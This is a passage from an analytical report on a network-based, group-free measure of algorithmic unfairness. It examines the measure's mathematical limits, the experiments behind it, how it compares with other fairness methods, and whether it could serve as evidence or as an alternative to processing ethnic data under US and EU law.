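(p/(p+q))² D and D + (q/(p+q))² (1 − D).

Under these assumptions, D is the square of the gap in approval rates. Rates of 75% and 25%, for example, give D = 0.5² = 0.25.

Each person's smoothed outcome combines the average for their ethnic group, weighted p/(p+q), with the average for people who share their other traits, weighted q/(p+q). At the lower limit, the other traits are unrelated to approvals, so the second average equals the overall mean and pulls everyone towards it. Every difference therefore shrinks to p/(p+q) of its original size, and the index squares that fraction.

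At the upper limit, the other traits separate approved applicants from refused ones exactly. The measure then includes all the inequality between ethnic groups, plus part of the inequality within them, equal to (q/(p+q))² × (1 − D).

| Approval rates | D | Range if p = q | Range if p = 9q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 0 | 0 to 0.25 | 0 to 0.01 |
| 57.5% and 42.5% | 0.0225 | 0.006 to 0.267 | 0.018 to 0.032 |
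| 75% and 25% | 0.25 | 0.0625 to 0.4375 | 0.203 to 0.258 |

If ethnicity and the other traits matter equally, a reading of 0.25 could come from an ethnic gap of 50 percentage points or from no ethnic gap. By these formulas, the ranges for a 15-point gap and for no gap overlap unless ethnicity accounts for more than about 87% of the similarity. Friendships probably don't depend that heavily on one trait, yet a lender would want to detect gaps of around 15 points.

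An analyst cannot normally work out p and q from the network either, because separating the effect of ethnicity from that of education requires data on both. The formulas therefore show how wrong the measure can be in principle, but they do not give an error margin for a particular result.

The lower limit is also slightly too high in some cases, so it is not a strict guarantee. Suppose two ethnic groups of 32 people each have 24 and 8 approvals, so that D = 0.25, and another trait has as much weight as ethnicity. The trait is shared by 22 people in the group with more approvals and 10 in the other, but only 14 of these 32 people get loans. The measure is then about 0.055, below the formula's minimum of 0.0625. The proof does not account for traits that partly offset the ethnic gap.

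### What the experiments tested

Liu and colleagues tested their method on four public datasets that contain both a network and a recorded characteristic. They hid the characteristic from the method and used it afterwards to check the results. Assortativity measures how much people tend to connect with others who share the characteristic. It is 1 if people connect only with their own group, and about 0 if group membership makes no difference to who connects with whom.

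| Network | Members | Characteristic | Assortativity |
|---|---|---|---|
| US political blogs, 2004 | 1,222 | Liberal or conservative | 0.81 |
| Email at a European research institution | 339 | Department | 0.72 |
| Last.fm music service, Asia | 2,785 | Country | 0.90 |
| Deezer music service, Europe | 1,090 | Gender | 0.02 |

The researchers removed small groups from the networks to highlight the community structure. They also removed people with fewer than five connections from every network except the blogs. An auditor would probably have to work with messier networks.

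In one experiment, researchers corrected yes-or-no decisions on the blog and email networks. They first gave all the positive decisions to certain groups to create an extreme disparity. They then used software to change as few decisions as possible while raising everyone's smoothed outcome to at least a chosen minimum. The number of positive decisions stayed constant. As the researchers raised the minimum, inequality between liberal and conservative blogs fell from 0.85 to 0.04, with 32% of decisions changed. Inequality between departments in the email network fell from 2.45 to 0.09, with 29% changed. The inequality index can exceed 1 when few people get a positive decision.

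These corrections also depended on people's positions in the network. Less connected blogs were more likely to end up with a positive decision, while the email network generally showed the reverse. A lender using the same method might therefore favor or penalize applicants for having many friends.

Another experiment examined how information, such as news of a job opening, spreads through a network. The researchers chose a few people to receive the news first and assumed that each informed person would pass it to each uninformed contact with a fixed probability. Their method chose the first recipients one at a time, each time adding the person who most raised the lowest smoothed chance of hearing the news. On the blog network, this left less inequality between the groups than the rival methods did, regardless of the number of first recipients. On Last.fm it outperformed them with more than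 10 first recipients, and on the email network it usually did so with more than 20.

*Fairness in Social Influence Maximization via Optimal Transport* (2024) found that choosing starting people without regard to groups produces unequal access mainly when homophily, the tendency to connect with similar people, is moderate. Access tended to be fairly equal in well-mixed and highly segregated networks. This is a problem for a network-based measure, because moderate homophily also makes the groups harder to distinguish.

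The last experiment tested music recommendations, aiming to show each artist or track equally often to different groups while still giving users music they would like. On Last.fm, where users' connections closely followed their countries, the group-free method did better than equalizing exposure between individual users, though not as well as a method that used everyone's country. On Deezer, it did no better than equalizing exposure between individuals, and far worse than a method that used gender.

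Liu and colleagues blame the sparseness of the Deezer network, where people mostly listen to music and make few connections. But a denser network would not have helped if its connections were equally unrelated to gender. Social science research suggests that race and ethnicity are the strongest source of homophily in people's personal networks, followed by age, religion, education, occupation and gender, roughly in that order. The method may therefore work better for ethnicity than for gender, though this varies by network.

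These experiments mainly show that the method can reduce a disparity. They do not show how closely the network-based figure matches the true one, which an auditor would need to know. A correction can work even when the measurement behind it is inaccurate, because spreading positive decisions across the whole network usually spreads them across groups too. None of the experiments involves race, credit or hiring.

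The researchers also had an advantage that an auditor would lack. In the information experiment, they reported the number of dimensions that most reduced inequality between the hidden groups, although other settings did about as well. They also reported the best settings in the music experiment.

### Community detection and measures of local clustering

A simpler way to use a network is to divide it into communities and compare their average outcomes. Community detection algorithms such as Louvain look for sets of people with many connections among themselves and few to outsiders, and assign everyone to one of these unnamed groups.

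On the blog network, community detection mistakenly found small, disconnected communities. A method that tries to help the worst-off community may then fail completely, because the information is unlikely to reach all of them. Liu and colleagues present avoiding this problem as an advantage of their group-free method, which draws no sharp boundaries. But part of the difference in results came from the goal they had set for the community-based method. That method did much better on the blog and Last.fm networks when they maximized the total benefit across communities instead. On Last.fm, it then roughly matched the group-free method when many people received the information first. The two methods also did about equally well at recommending music on Last.fm.

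Moran's I, an older measure from geography, also needs no groups. It shows whether connected places or people tend to have similar outcomes. Among the six loan applicants it is −0.43, because five of the seven friendships link an approved applicant to a refused one. Yet Ana's circle has twice the approval rate of Dev's. The group-free measure detects this because it also includes indirect connections and each person's own outcome. Moran's I is easier to calculate but hard to compare between networks.

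*Perceived Fairness in Networks* (2025) studies how fair a decision looks to someone who can see only the outcomes of people near them in the network. For example, if Cleo is refused a loan and her three friends all get one, she might conclude that the lender treated her unfairly, even though her group got more approvals. The paper shows that people can perceive discrimination even when approval rates are equal across groups, especially if people in the network connect mostly with others like themselves (strong homophily).

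### Individual fairness uses similarity for the opposite purpose

Individual fairness is the principle that similar people should receive similar decisions. Like the group-free measure, it needs no group labels, but it normally defines similarity by what should matter for the decision, such as income and debts for a loan. In the group-free measure, similarity is a proxy for belonging to the same social group, and the aim is to spread good outcomes across people who are not similar.

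*FairExpand* (2025) measures individual unfairness by multiplying the squared difference between two people's results by how similar the two people are, then summing over all pairs. Applying this formula and the group-free measure to the same strict-block kernel shows how much their purposes differ.

| Applicants approved | Individual unfairness | Group-free measure |
|---|---|---|
| Ana, Ben and Dev | 8 | 0.111 |
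| Ana, Ben and Cleo | 0 | 1 |

Approving everyone in Ana's circle and nobody in Dev's removes all individual unfairness, because people who are similar according to the kernel get the same decision. But it also creates the largest possible gap in approval rates between the groups. A company that used a social network to define similarity in an individual fairness tool could therefore make discrimination worse.

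In *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics*, Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025) say that it is difficult to choose a suitable definition of similarity for individual fairness, and that treating similar people consistently can still leave disparities between groups. *Measuring Individual User Fairness with User Similarity and Effectiveness Disparity* (2026) found that existing measures for recommendation systems considered either how similar users were or how well the system served them, but not both, and proposed one that combines them.

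### Searching for badly treated clusters

*Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* applied a clustering tool to DUO's risk scores. The tool uses the information in students' files instead of a social network. It starts with everyone in one cluster and repeatedly splits the cluster in which treatment varies most, until further splits would make the clusters too small. To reduce false alarms, the auditors held back a fifth of the data to test whether the differences between clusters were statistically significant.

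For 214,599 students in 2014, the tool found three clusters.

| Typical students | Students | High risk score | Estimated non-European background |
|---|---|---|---|
| At university, often living far from their parents | 56,354 | 3% | 10% |
| In higher professional education | 123,203 | 19% | 17% |
| In vocational education, living closer to their parents | 35,042 | 50% | 41% |

The tool did not use the students' origins. The auditors estimated the last column afterwards from official statistics for each combination of education, age and distance from parents. The vocational cluster had both the highest rate of high risk scores and the largest share of students with a non-European background, so the tool would have led investigators to the right group.

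The difference in risk scores between clusters is less surprising, because the tool built the clusters from the same three facts that DUO used to calculate the scores. The important finding was the link to ethnic origin, which required outside statistics to detect. The auditors accept that clusters alone cannot establish unlawful discrimination, and they recommend the tool as a starting point for human experts.

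A cluster tool gives investigators a description they can follow up, such as vocational students who live near their parents, while the group-free measure gives an overall figure and a map of smoothed outcomes. But a cluster tool also places every student in a group, which Liu and colleagues intend to avoid.

Some training methods are designed to protect whichever group a model serves worst, without first identifying its members. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* calls this Rawlsian fairness, after the philosopher John Rawls, who argued that society should improve the position of its least advantaged members. *Optimisation Strategies for Ensuring Fairness in Machine Learning* (2024) describes versions that minimize the model's average error in the worst case, such as in parts of the data where it makes many mistakes. *Fast algorithms to improve fair information access in networks*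 (2024) applies a similar idea to individuals by trying to help the person least likely to receive information.

Wang and colleagues warn that the people with the worst results may simply be those a model misclassifies, including outliers, rather than members of a disadvantaged group. A lender also never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, so it can measure errors only among those it approved.

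### Later work has returned to inferring groups

Liu and colleagues tried to avoid inferring people's missing characteristics, but several later methods do so. *fairGNN-WOD* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) infers each person's characteristic from the network and other data, then tries to remove its influence on the model's predictions. *fairGNN-WOD* objects that nothing guarantees the groups found by the group-free method match the demographic groups of interest. The group-free method does not produce a list of groups, but the objection still applies to its similarities, which may reflect occupation more than ethnicity.

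One of its three tests used records of credit card defaults. The gap in favorable predictions between age groups was 11.7 percentage points with an ordinary network model and 3.6 points with the new method, while accuracy fell from 78.1% to 75.4%. The network linked customers with similar spending and payment patterns rather than friends, so the test does not show that friendships can reveal discrimination in lending. The other tests used a Slovak social network and compared users from different regions. *fairGNN-WOD* compared its own method with six others, but not with the group-free method.

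The same research group also infers the missing characteristic in *Towards Fair Graph Learning without Demographic Information* (Wang, Hoang and colleagues, 2025). Its *Fairness-Aware Graph Representation Learning with Limited Demographic Information* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) assumes that some people's characteristics are known and uses them to estimate the rest. *Grad2Fair* (2026) continues the work on networks without demographic data. But nobody appears to have published a comparison between the group-free measure and the gap by recorded race for real lending or hiring decisions, which is the test an auditor would most want.

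### The network an audit would need

For such a test, the lender would need the social network of its whole region, including people who never applied for a loan, to work out how similar its applicants are. Suppose its 10,000 applicants are a random sample of a region of five million people, and each has 200 friends. The average applicant would have only 0.4 friends among the other applicants, too few to produce useful similarities. A social media company already has the network of its own users, which makes the method easier to apply to its advertisements than to a bank's loans.

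Even a complete record of online connections may be a poor guide to people's social groups, because some connections result from the platform's suggestions. *How Predicted Links Influence Network Evolution* (2026) points out that the usual measures of homophily do not distinguish people's own preferences from the effects of such suggestions. If a platform changed its suggestions, the kernel could change too, and the measured inequality could rise or fall even if the decisions under audit stayed the same.

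## What a group-free measure can and cannot do in law

A group-free measure could warn a company that its decisions correlate with the structure of a social network, but it could not prove discrimination without other evidence. As of December 2026, no court, regulator or equality body appears to have ruled on such a measure. Statutes and case law settle much of what a claimant must prove and when a company may use ethnic data, but how those rules apply to a network-based score must be inferred. A court could disagree with any of the inferences below.

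Legal scholarship offers little guidance on group-free measures. The closest work, *Proxy Fairness under the European Data Protection Regulation and the AI Act* (Papageorgiou, 2024), mostly assumes that an analyst infers each person's missing attribute. Only a footnote mentions methods that treat proxies as a "very rough signal" of unfairness without inferring anything about individuals, which is roughly what a group-free measure does.

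### The same score for opposite harms

Suppose the lender's 10,000 applicants form two equal groups, and the network separates the groups perfectly. The lender approves 60% of one group and 45% of the other. For two equal groups, Liu and colleagues reduce the measure to the difference between the rates divided by their sum, all squared:

((0.60 − 0.45) / (0.60 + 0.45))² ≈ 0.020.

Squaring removes the sign, so swapping the two groups' outcomes leaves the score unchanged. The score is also the same if the network divides people by something other than race.

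| What the network separates | Approval rates | Score |
|---|---|---|
| White and Black applicants | White 60%, Black 45% | 0.020 |
| White and Black applicants | White 45%, Black 60% | 0.020 |
| Office and manual workers, with the same racial mix and no racial gap | Office 60%, manual 45% | 0.020 |

A Black applicant could use the first result, but she does not know that it is the first. A white applicant could use the second. Nobody could use the third to show a racial disparity, and occupation is not a protected attribute.

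The smoothed outcomes would not show whether a racial group is worse off, because finding out who is on the worse-off side of the network requires information about race, which the measure is meant to do without.

### In a US prima facie case

Title VII requires a disparate impact on the basis of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. The closest authority on an unnamed group is *Noel*, the New York housing lottery case. The disparate impact claim there failed for lack of "a particular minority group", even though the claimants' expert had racial data. This suggests that a claimant with only a network score would be in a weaker position. A segregation claim like the one in *Noel* would not help her either, because measuring racial segregation requires data on race.

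A court might not admit the score as evidence. Liu and colleagues published their method at an academic conference, which helps under *Daubert*, but nobody has established its error rate for race in lending or hiring. They acknowledge that an analyst may have to tune it several times, because the best settings differ from network to network. In the example with six applicants, changing one setting nearly halved the score. Opposing lawyers would ask how many settings the expert tried before choosing one.

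A claimant could get more from the method by combining it with a survey. If the network shows where outcomes are worst and a survey finds that most people there are Black, she can begin to make a racial comparison, though most of the proof would come from the survey.

The measure has one advantage in US law: it puts nobody in a racial category, which leaves little basis for the argument that measuring by race is a form of classifying by race. A lender that used group-free scores to choose between two equally accurate models would probably be safer than one that used a BISG estimate. The advantage would shrink if the lender wrote in an internal memo that it used the network as a stand-in for race, because the Justice Department's guidance treats a neutral criterion chosen for that reason as an unlawful proxy. Changing individual decisions based on people's positions in the network would be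 riskier still.

Nor would the score satisfy New York City's audit rules or Colorado's draft for life insurers, which both call for comparisons by race.

### In an EU claim

*Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2020) divides a prima facie case of discrimination in EU law into the disadvantaged group, the comparison group, the particular disadvantage and the evidence. A group-free score could help establish the disadvantage, since it shows that outcomes differ across a network, but it identifies neither group. Ordinary fairness metrics avoid this problem because they compare specified groups. *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (2023) notes that these groups are meant to be socially salient, much like those that protected characteristics define.

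EU law leaves somewhat more room for a group-free measure than US law does. Since the December 2025 ruling on Danish housing, the disadvantage does not have to fall on a single ethnic group. A claimant might therefore not need to show whether the people who fare worst are of Turkish, Moroccan or Somali background. She would still have to link the dividing line to ethnic origin, but a friendship network could just as easily be divided by education.

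*Danfoss* does not fill that gap, because the claimants there could already show that women earned less than men.

A claimant could still rely on the score as one fact among several. Suppose the lender's own records show high scores for two years, the lender never investigated, and it refuses to explain its decisions. Under *Meister*, a national court may take a refusal to disclose into account. A court might treat the ignored scores similarly, though none has done so. The claimant would also need evidence that points to ethnicity, such as a concentration of refusals in mainly Roma districts.

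### Must a company try it before using ethnic data?

Article 4a of the EU AI Act suggests a stronger role for the measure:

1. A company may process special-category data to find bias only if other data cannot do the job effectively.
2. A group-free measure uses other data.
3. A company must therefore try a group-free measure before it processes anyone's ethnicity.

The first premise restates a legal condition in the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which inserted Article 4a.

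If the whole argument were right, an ordinary ethnic audit could be unlawful because the company had skipped the network test. *On Algorithmic Fairness and the EU Regulations* describes a hypothetical challenge of this kind, in which academics publish a peer-reviewed paper showing that a government agency collected sensitive data unnecessarily, because census and archival data could have corrected the bias in its recruitment system. Academics could publish a similar paper about a social network.

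The argument has two weak points. A social network may itself be special-category data, and a measure that cannot identify the harmed group may not detect bias "effectively".

### Is a friendship network "other data"?

Liu and colleagues say that their method infers no group membership, even in its intermediate steps. That describes the calculation fairly, but the test under EU data protection law is broader. Under *OT* and the later rulings, data can count as revealing ethnic origin if someone could deduce it from them, whatever the company's purpose.

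Friendships can support such a deduction. Suppose 20% of people in a town have a Turkish background. On average, 60% of their friends share that background, compared with 10% of everyone else's friends. Learning that one of Ana's friends has a Turkish background raises the probability that she does too from 20% to 60%. If three of her friends do, and each is independent evidence, the probability rises to about 98%. Real friends tend to know each other, so three of them would usually be weaker evidence than that. But anyone who can see the names in the network can guess many of the friends' backgrounds.

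A reasonable counterargument is that, under the EDPB's 2021 guidelines, an ordinary list of contacts would probably fall outside Article 9, much like a stored surname.

The similarity kernel is harder to classify because the company calculates it in the hope that friends share an ethnicity. Papageorgiou suggests that a rough signal of unfairness might fall outside Article 9 under theories that depend on a company's intentions, but notes that the Court of Justice has implicitly rejected attempts to narrow the definition of sensitive data.

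The more closely the kernel follows ethnicity, the better the measure works, but the stronger the argument that the kernel reveals ethnicity. A kernel that follows ethnicity poorly is safer under Article 9, but a company then has little reason to use the measure instead of ethnic data.

A company might avoid the dilemma if the analysts saw only codes and knew nobody's background. They could then see that the codes for Ana and Ben belong together without learning what the two people have in common. But the company would still hold the key to the codes, so the kernel would remain personal data for the company.

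Some networks are sensitive for other reasons. Van Bekkum mentions Breeze, a Dutch dating app. In 2023 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights held that Breeze could and should adjust its algorithm to prevent discrimination, but Breeze had no exception that let it use ethnic data to do so. Article 4a now offers one. If Breeze first tried a group-free measure using its record of who matched with whom, it would be processing data that reveal users' sexual orientation. It would then need Article 4a for that measure too, even though the measure was meant to avoid relying on Article 4a.

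A general social network has a milder version of the same problem if it records who follows a church, a trade union or a political party. Under *Meta Platforms*, a few such items could bring the whole collection under the prohibition if they cannot be separated from the rest of the data.

### Can detection be "effective" if the group stays unknown?

What a group-free measure can do in law depends partly on what counts as bias, which the AI Act does not define, as Van Bekkum points out. Article 4a covers biases that harm fundamental rights as well as those that lead to unlawful discrimination. A company could use a group-free measure to find out whether its system favors some social circles over others, but not whether the system disadvantages people of Moroccan background.

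Scholars mostly read the necessity test in ways that count against a group-free measure as a substitute for sensitive data. Papageorgiou argues that a company has to prefer a less intrusive method only if it is comparably effective and reasonable in practice. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* suggests asking whether other data could achieve "equivalent" results. Van Bekkum similarly takes the view that finding effects on a specific ethnic group requires sensitive data.

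By these standards the measure falls well short, because other traits that shape friendships can produce the same reading as an ethnic gap.

The best authority for the opposite view is *Schecke* (2010), a case about publishing the names of people who received EU farm subsidies. Van Bekkum cites it for the rule that a measure is unnecessary if less intrusive ones could "still contribute effectively" to its aim. A group-free test could contribute by showing where to look for ethnic bias. That supports using the group-free test as a first stage, though it would not replace the test that follows.

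The network test may not even be less intrusive. Papageorgiou lists the volume and type of data, the possibility of linking them and the risk of misuse as relevant factors. In an earlier example, a recruiter needed the ethnicity of about 4,000 applicants to detect a six-point gap reliably. A network of five million people with 200 friends each contains 500 million friendships, and nearly all of the five million never applied for the job. Asking 4,000 applicants one question, which they can decline to answer, looks less intrusive.

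The most defensible reading is that a company must consider a group-free measure but need not always run one. A recruiter with no network could address the measure in one sentence of its written record. A social media company that already has a suitable network would need a better reason not to run one. The joint guidelines from the EDPB and the Commission could clarify this. According to IAPP, an EDPB official has said that they will address bias detection and include concrete examples.

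### Who has a network and may use it?

Social media companies are the obvious users of the method, which Liu and colleagues recommend for internet platforms that already hold network data. Few lenders or employers have comparable data.

A bank could build a network from transfers between its customers. But payment records include union dues, donations to churches and bills from clinics, so the bank would have trouble arguing that it was using ordinary data.

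An employer could use its staff's emails to study an AI system that recommends promotions, but not one that screens outside applicants. However, in the network that Liu and colleagues tested, email contacts closely matched department membership, so an employer's score might mostly reflect that some departments promote more people than others.

A company that already has the data may still not be allowed to use them for an audit. The GDPR limits the re-use of personal data for incompatible purposes, and people join a social network to keep in touch with friends, not to help a lender test its credit model. A lender would probably rely on legitimate interest as its legal basis. Van Bekkum explains that this basis fails if people could not reasonably have expected the processing. A loan applicant would hardly expect the lender to study her friends, and her friends may not know that she applied.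 A platform that checks how its own software distributes job advertisements has a better case.

Consent is difficult because a friendship involves two people. If 60% of users agree to the audit and their choices are independent, both people consent in only 36% of friendships. The choices are unlikely to be independent, since members of a distrustful community may refuse together, leaving the auditor without data from the part of the network where it is most needed.

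If a network counts as special-category data, the ban on sharing in Article 4a would probably stop a platform from passing it to a lender. Van Bekkum thinks a company may still receive anonymized data from an organization that collected it legitimately. But networks are hard to anonymize, because the pattern of a person's connections can be enough to identify them.

### How the four sources of evidence compare

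| | Self-reported data | Name-and-address estimates | Aggregate official statistics | Group-free measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data needed | Each person's answer | Names, addresses and population tables | Published figures, or a statistics office willing to match lists | A social network that includes the people assessed |
| Main source of error | People who decline may differ from those who answer | Race may affect outcomes even among people with similar names and addresses | Published figures may not fit the applicants, and official categories may be too broad | Other traits also shape friendships, and the settings affect the score |
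| Can it name the harmed group? | Yes | Yes, on average | Yes, within the official categories | No |
| Use as US evidence | Standard proof of a disparity | Accepted in *Clerveaux*, a voting case, but largely untested at trial in lending | Accepted in *Dothard* and other cases if it fits the claim | No known ruling, and probably inadequate alone |
| EU data protection status | Special-category data if it concerns ethnicity | Almost certainly special-category data if it concerns ethnicity | The company can receive totals without holding ethnic data, but needs a legal basis to send its lists | Unsettled, and dependent on what the network reveals |

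If a statistics office will match lists, its totals are usually the best choice for a European company. The group-free measure is most useful to a company that cannot get such totals regularly but already holds a network.

### An alarm that leads to a targeted test

Such a company could use the measure as an internal alarm. For example, a platform that wants to monitor how it distributes job advertisements could proceed in four steps.

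1. Calculate the score for each advertisement, and shuffle the outcomes many times to see whether chance could explain it.
2. If the score is unusually high, find the parts of the network where people rarely see the advertisement.
3. Obtain ethnic data for samples of users from those parts and from the rest of the network, or ask a statistics office for totals.
4. Correct any ethnic disparity, keep the totals and delete the individual data.

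The comparison sample matters because a survey of only the badly served users would show their backgrounds, but not whether other users of the same background are also badly served.

This design fits the strict necessity test fairly well. Van Bekkum argues that precise and targeted processing is more likely to pass, and recommends testing a subsample where possible. The platform could explain in its written record why it needed ethnic data on 4,000 users for one advertisement, instead of on every user all the time.

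The Dutch student-grant audit is the best real-world example of the idea, although it used a clustering tool instead of a social network. The tool pointed to the right students in the 2014 data, and *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* found a similar pattern among about 50,000 students from 2019. However, the auditors already knew about the bias from an earlier audit that used official statistics. Nobody appears to have tested this kind of warning on a system whose bias was still unknown.

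*Reducing Population-level Inequality Can Improve Demographic Group Fairness* (Ghosh, 2024) studied the tweets of 174,000 Twitter users during 2021. Measures of how unequally tweets were seen, such as the Gini coefficient, need no demographic data. They tended to rise with average disparities by gender, race and age, but were only weakly linked to worst-case disparities. Ghosh recommends them as a possible proxy for average disparities. They may still miss a small group that a system treats very badly.

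If a group-free measure does not flag a system, that is only weak evidence that the system has no serious ethnic gap. Suppose 20 of 100 systems have such a gap, and the measure flags 60% of those and 30% of the others. Of the 64 systems it does not flag, 8 (12.5%) would still have a serious gap, compared with 20% of all 100.

| | Serious ethnic gap | No serious gap | Share with a serious gap |
|---|---|---|---|
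| Alarm sounds | 12 | 24 | 33% |
| Alarm stays quiet | 8 | 56 | 12.5% |

In this example, when a group-free measure does not flag a system, the chance of a serious gap falls from 20% to 12.5%. That drop is too small for a company to tell a regulator that its system is fair. The figures are invented because nobody appears to have published real ones for a group-free measure. A company would also need to run the targeted test on some unflagged systems to find out how often the measure misses a serious gap.

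Using a group-free measure as an alarm also creates legal risk. *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness* (2022) notes that a company that learns of discrimination without a plan to fix it may expose itself to liability. A high score does not by itself give a company that knowledge, but after several high scores it would struggle to explain why it never checked. In the United States, a lender could argue that the results are privileged as a self-test, because a social network is not part of its loan files. No court appears to have considered that argument. A company should therefore decide before the first run which score will trigger a targeted test and where it will lawfully get the ethnicity data for that test.
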